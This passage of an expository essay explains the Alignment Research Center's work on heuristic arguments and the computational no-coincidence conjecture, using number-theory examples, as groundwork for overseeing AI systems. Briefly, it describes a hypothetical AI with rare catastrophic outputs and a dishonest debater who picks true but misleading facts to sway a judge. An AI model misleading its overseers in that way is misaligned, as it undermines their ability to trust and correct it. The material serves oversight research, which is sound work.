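3. For ten digits, the chance of a match is at most 8 in 9 billion. The limit falls by a factor of ten with each extra digit. Adding up all lengths from ten digits onwards gives just under one in a billion.
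4. Shorter numbers are easy to check. A power of 5 ends in 5, so only powers of 2 that begin with 5 matter. Below a billion these are 512, 524,288 and 536,870,912. Backwards they are 215, 882,425 and 219,078,635, and none of these is a power of 5.

The judge can verify everything in this short argument tree except the assumption in step 2. The tree covers infinitely many cases, which direct checking could not do.

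Estimates like this can also cover probabilities too small to measure. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI whose output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds once in a million runs, and the structure of the AI shows that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10^−18. Measuring it directly would take about 10^18 test runs, while estimating the three chances separately takes about three million. But if the conditions in fact always occur together, the true chance is one in a million, a trillion times higher.

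### How one new consideration can overturn an estimate

The one-in-a-billion figure for Dyson's claim covers only bad luck. It doesn't include the chance that step 2 is wrong because somebody overlooked a connection. Christiano and colleagues call this second uncertainty defeasibility, and they have no number for it.

Step 2 is slightly wrong. A tenth of random numbers end in 0, but no power of 2 does. Correcting for the actual behavior of the first and last digits lowers the estimate by about 30%. Reversing a number also keeps the sum of its digits, and therefore its remainder when divided by 9. Powers of 2 and powers of 5 are never divisible by 3, so each can leave only six of the nine possible remainders, which makes a match about 50% more likely. The two corrections nearly cancel. If the question were about powers of 3 instead of powers of 5, the remainders would settle it, because a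 reversed power of 2 is never divisible by 3.

The same reasoning can also fail badly. There are about 0.54 × 10^(k/3) cubes with k digits. Repeating steps 2 and 3 with these numbers gives less than one chance in a billion that any cube of 28 digits or more is still a cube when written backwards. But 1,000,000,001 cubed is

1,000,000,003,000,000,003,000,000,001

which is the same number backwards. It also works with any larger number of zeros in the middle of 1,000,000,001, so the claim has infinitely many exceptions. Anyone who multiplies out (10^m + 1)³ can see why, but the estimate gives no warning of it.

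Christiano and colleagues describe a case where a new consideration reversed an estimate in the other direction. Fermat's last theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. For n = 3, presuming independence gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists. It predicts about three solutions with numbers up to a million, but a search finds none. Bad luck alone would produce that result about 5% of the time. The real reason is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. A careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so without small solutions there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0.

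The estimate works much better for n = 4. It starts with a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Checking one small case lowers this to 2.3%, allowing for common factors lowers it to 1.4%, and two more corrections raise it to 2.2%. Searching more small cases then makes a solution very unlikely. The method also did better than Leonhard Euler, who conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions. It predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies found a solution in 1988, and the smallest has d = 422,481.

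Christiano and colleagues consider the n = 3 case unusual. After sampling Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory, they guess that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the problems. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because nobody has an exact standard for telling good heuristic arguments from spurious ones. They define a "heuristic estimator" as a program that reads a set of such arguments and returns a best guess. They list six properties that a good one should have, but know of no program that has all six. Someone judging a heuristic argument therefore has no equivalent of a proof assistant's kernel to rely on.

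True considerations can also mislead. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nobody knows which, so the best guess for their sum is 0. Someone proves that A is +1, and the best guess rises to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1 and the proof made the guess worse. This sometimes happens by accident, but a dishonest debater can look for such facts on purpose. The judge therefore has to trust that people have searched for connections fairly as well as thoroughly.

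### The no-coincidence conjecture

Overlooked connections would be less worrying if they always had a short description that somebody could show the judge. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a principle of this kind, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, he would expect an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

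The Alignment Research Center's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into an exact conjecture about reversible circuits. Each circuit takes 3n bits as input and outputs 3n bits, and no two inputs give the same output. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For example, the circuit that flips every bit has property P, since it turns the final zeros into ones.

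For most circuits, P would be an astonishing coincidence. Take n = 20. About a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and a random output ends in 20 zeros about once in a million times. We would therefore expect about a million inputs to break the rule. If the outputs were random, the chance that none did would be e^(−2^20), or about 1 in 10^455,000. The conjecture is that there is a fast algorithm V which reads a circuit C and a text π, such that:

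- for every circuit C that has property P, there is a text π that makes V accept, and its length is at most some fixed power of the size of C;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no text makes V accept.

The text π is a kind of certificate. Under the first clause, which is a form of completeness, every correct answer of the form "this circuit has property P" comes with a short explanation that a limited checker can use. The conjecture is therefore a version of the weak factored cognition hypothesis restricted to one kind of fact, with a computer as the judge.

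The second clause is much weaker than soundness, because V may accept many circuits that don't have property P. For example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n in no discernible pattern has about a 37% chance of having P. V has to accept every circuit of this kind that has P, and may have no way to tell them from the rest.

If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false. Take a logical formula with n variables and build a circuit that reads three strings x, y and z of n bits each. If x is a solution of the formula, the circuit changes nothing. Otherwise it flips every bit of z. This circuit has property P exactly when the formula has no solution, so a V that rejected every circuit without P would provide short certificates for all formulas without solutions.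 (A footnote in *A computational no-coincidence principle* has this the wrong way round.) The V in the conjecture can avoid this problem because circuits built like this are a tiny fraction of all circuits. It can accept every one of them as "visibly structured" without determining whether the formula has a solution.

### Evidence for the conjecture and what would refute it

The main reason to believe the conjecture is that there are too few circuits for us to expect any to have property P by luck. The family of random circuits that the Alignment Research Center suggests contains fewer than 10^70,000 circuits with n = 20. If each had a 1 in 10^455,000 chance of having P by luck, we would expect none to. Any circuit that does have P should therefore have some special structure. But this argument is itself heuristic, since it treats a circuit's outputs as random, and it doesn't establish that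 the structure has a short description.

The other evidence is limited. In the discussion below *A computational no-coincidence principle*, its authors report experiments with small circuits that have property P. They could easily see why each circuit had the property by looking at it, but this may not be true of large circuits. They also proved a similar principle for triangles in networks. If a network has far more triangles than chance would produce, there is a short text that lets a very fast checker confirm that something is unusual. They consider this result relatively uninteresting, because networks of this kind aren't complicated enough for much to be hidden in them.

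One reader objected that most true statements about computation are arbitrary, with no explanation shorter than running the computation. For example, a program may stop after exactly 100 steps for no particular reason. The authors agreed that ordinary coincidences need no explanation. A one-in-a-hundred event will happen about ten times in a thousand tries. They chose property P because it is so unlikely that it would not be expected to occur by chance, even among the huge number of circuits. The reader replied that any system of heuristic explanations would still have blind spots like those Gödel found in proof systems. According to the authors, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

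To refute it, someone would have to show that every fast V fails, either because V accepts some text for more than 1% of random circuits, or because some circuits with property P have no short enough text that V accepts. As another reader noticed, an explicit list of circuits that have the property but no short explanation would probably not work. The refutation would have to include a proof that they all have the property, and that proof could serve as the explanation. A refutation could instead show that every V misses some circuit, without identifying the circuit.

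*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out how hard it would be to refute the conjecture, though its author leans towards thinking the conjecture false. If NP = coNP, a suitable V exists, so a refutation would prove that NP and coNP are different. That would also prove that P and NP are different, settling the most famous open problem in computer science. The Alignment Research Center thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. The conjecture may therefore be a correct answer with no proof, which people can support only by heuristic argument.

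Even if the conjecture is true, using it for oversight would require finding V and then finding the explanation for each case. Cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no fast method can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. An explanation might then exist that nobody could find by studying the finished program. The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid this by recording the structure of a neural network as training creates it. It also expects some explanations to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so a human judge would have to trust the program that checks them.

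The research is at an early stage. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a method that estimates the average output of one simple type of neural network from its weights. For networks with random weights, this is more efficient than running them on random inputs. Trained networks are harder because an estimate has to account for their structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview by an ARC researcher, says the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to point out structure and use it in an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".
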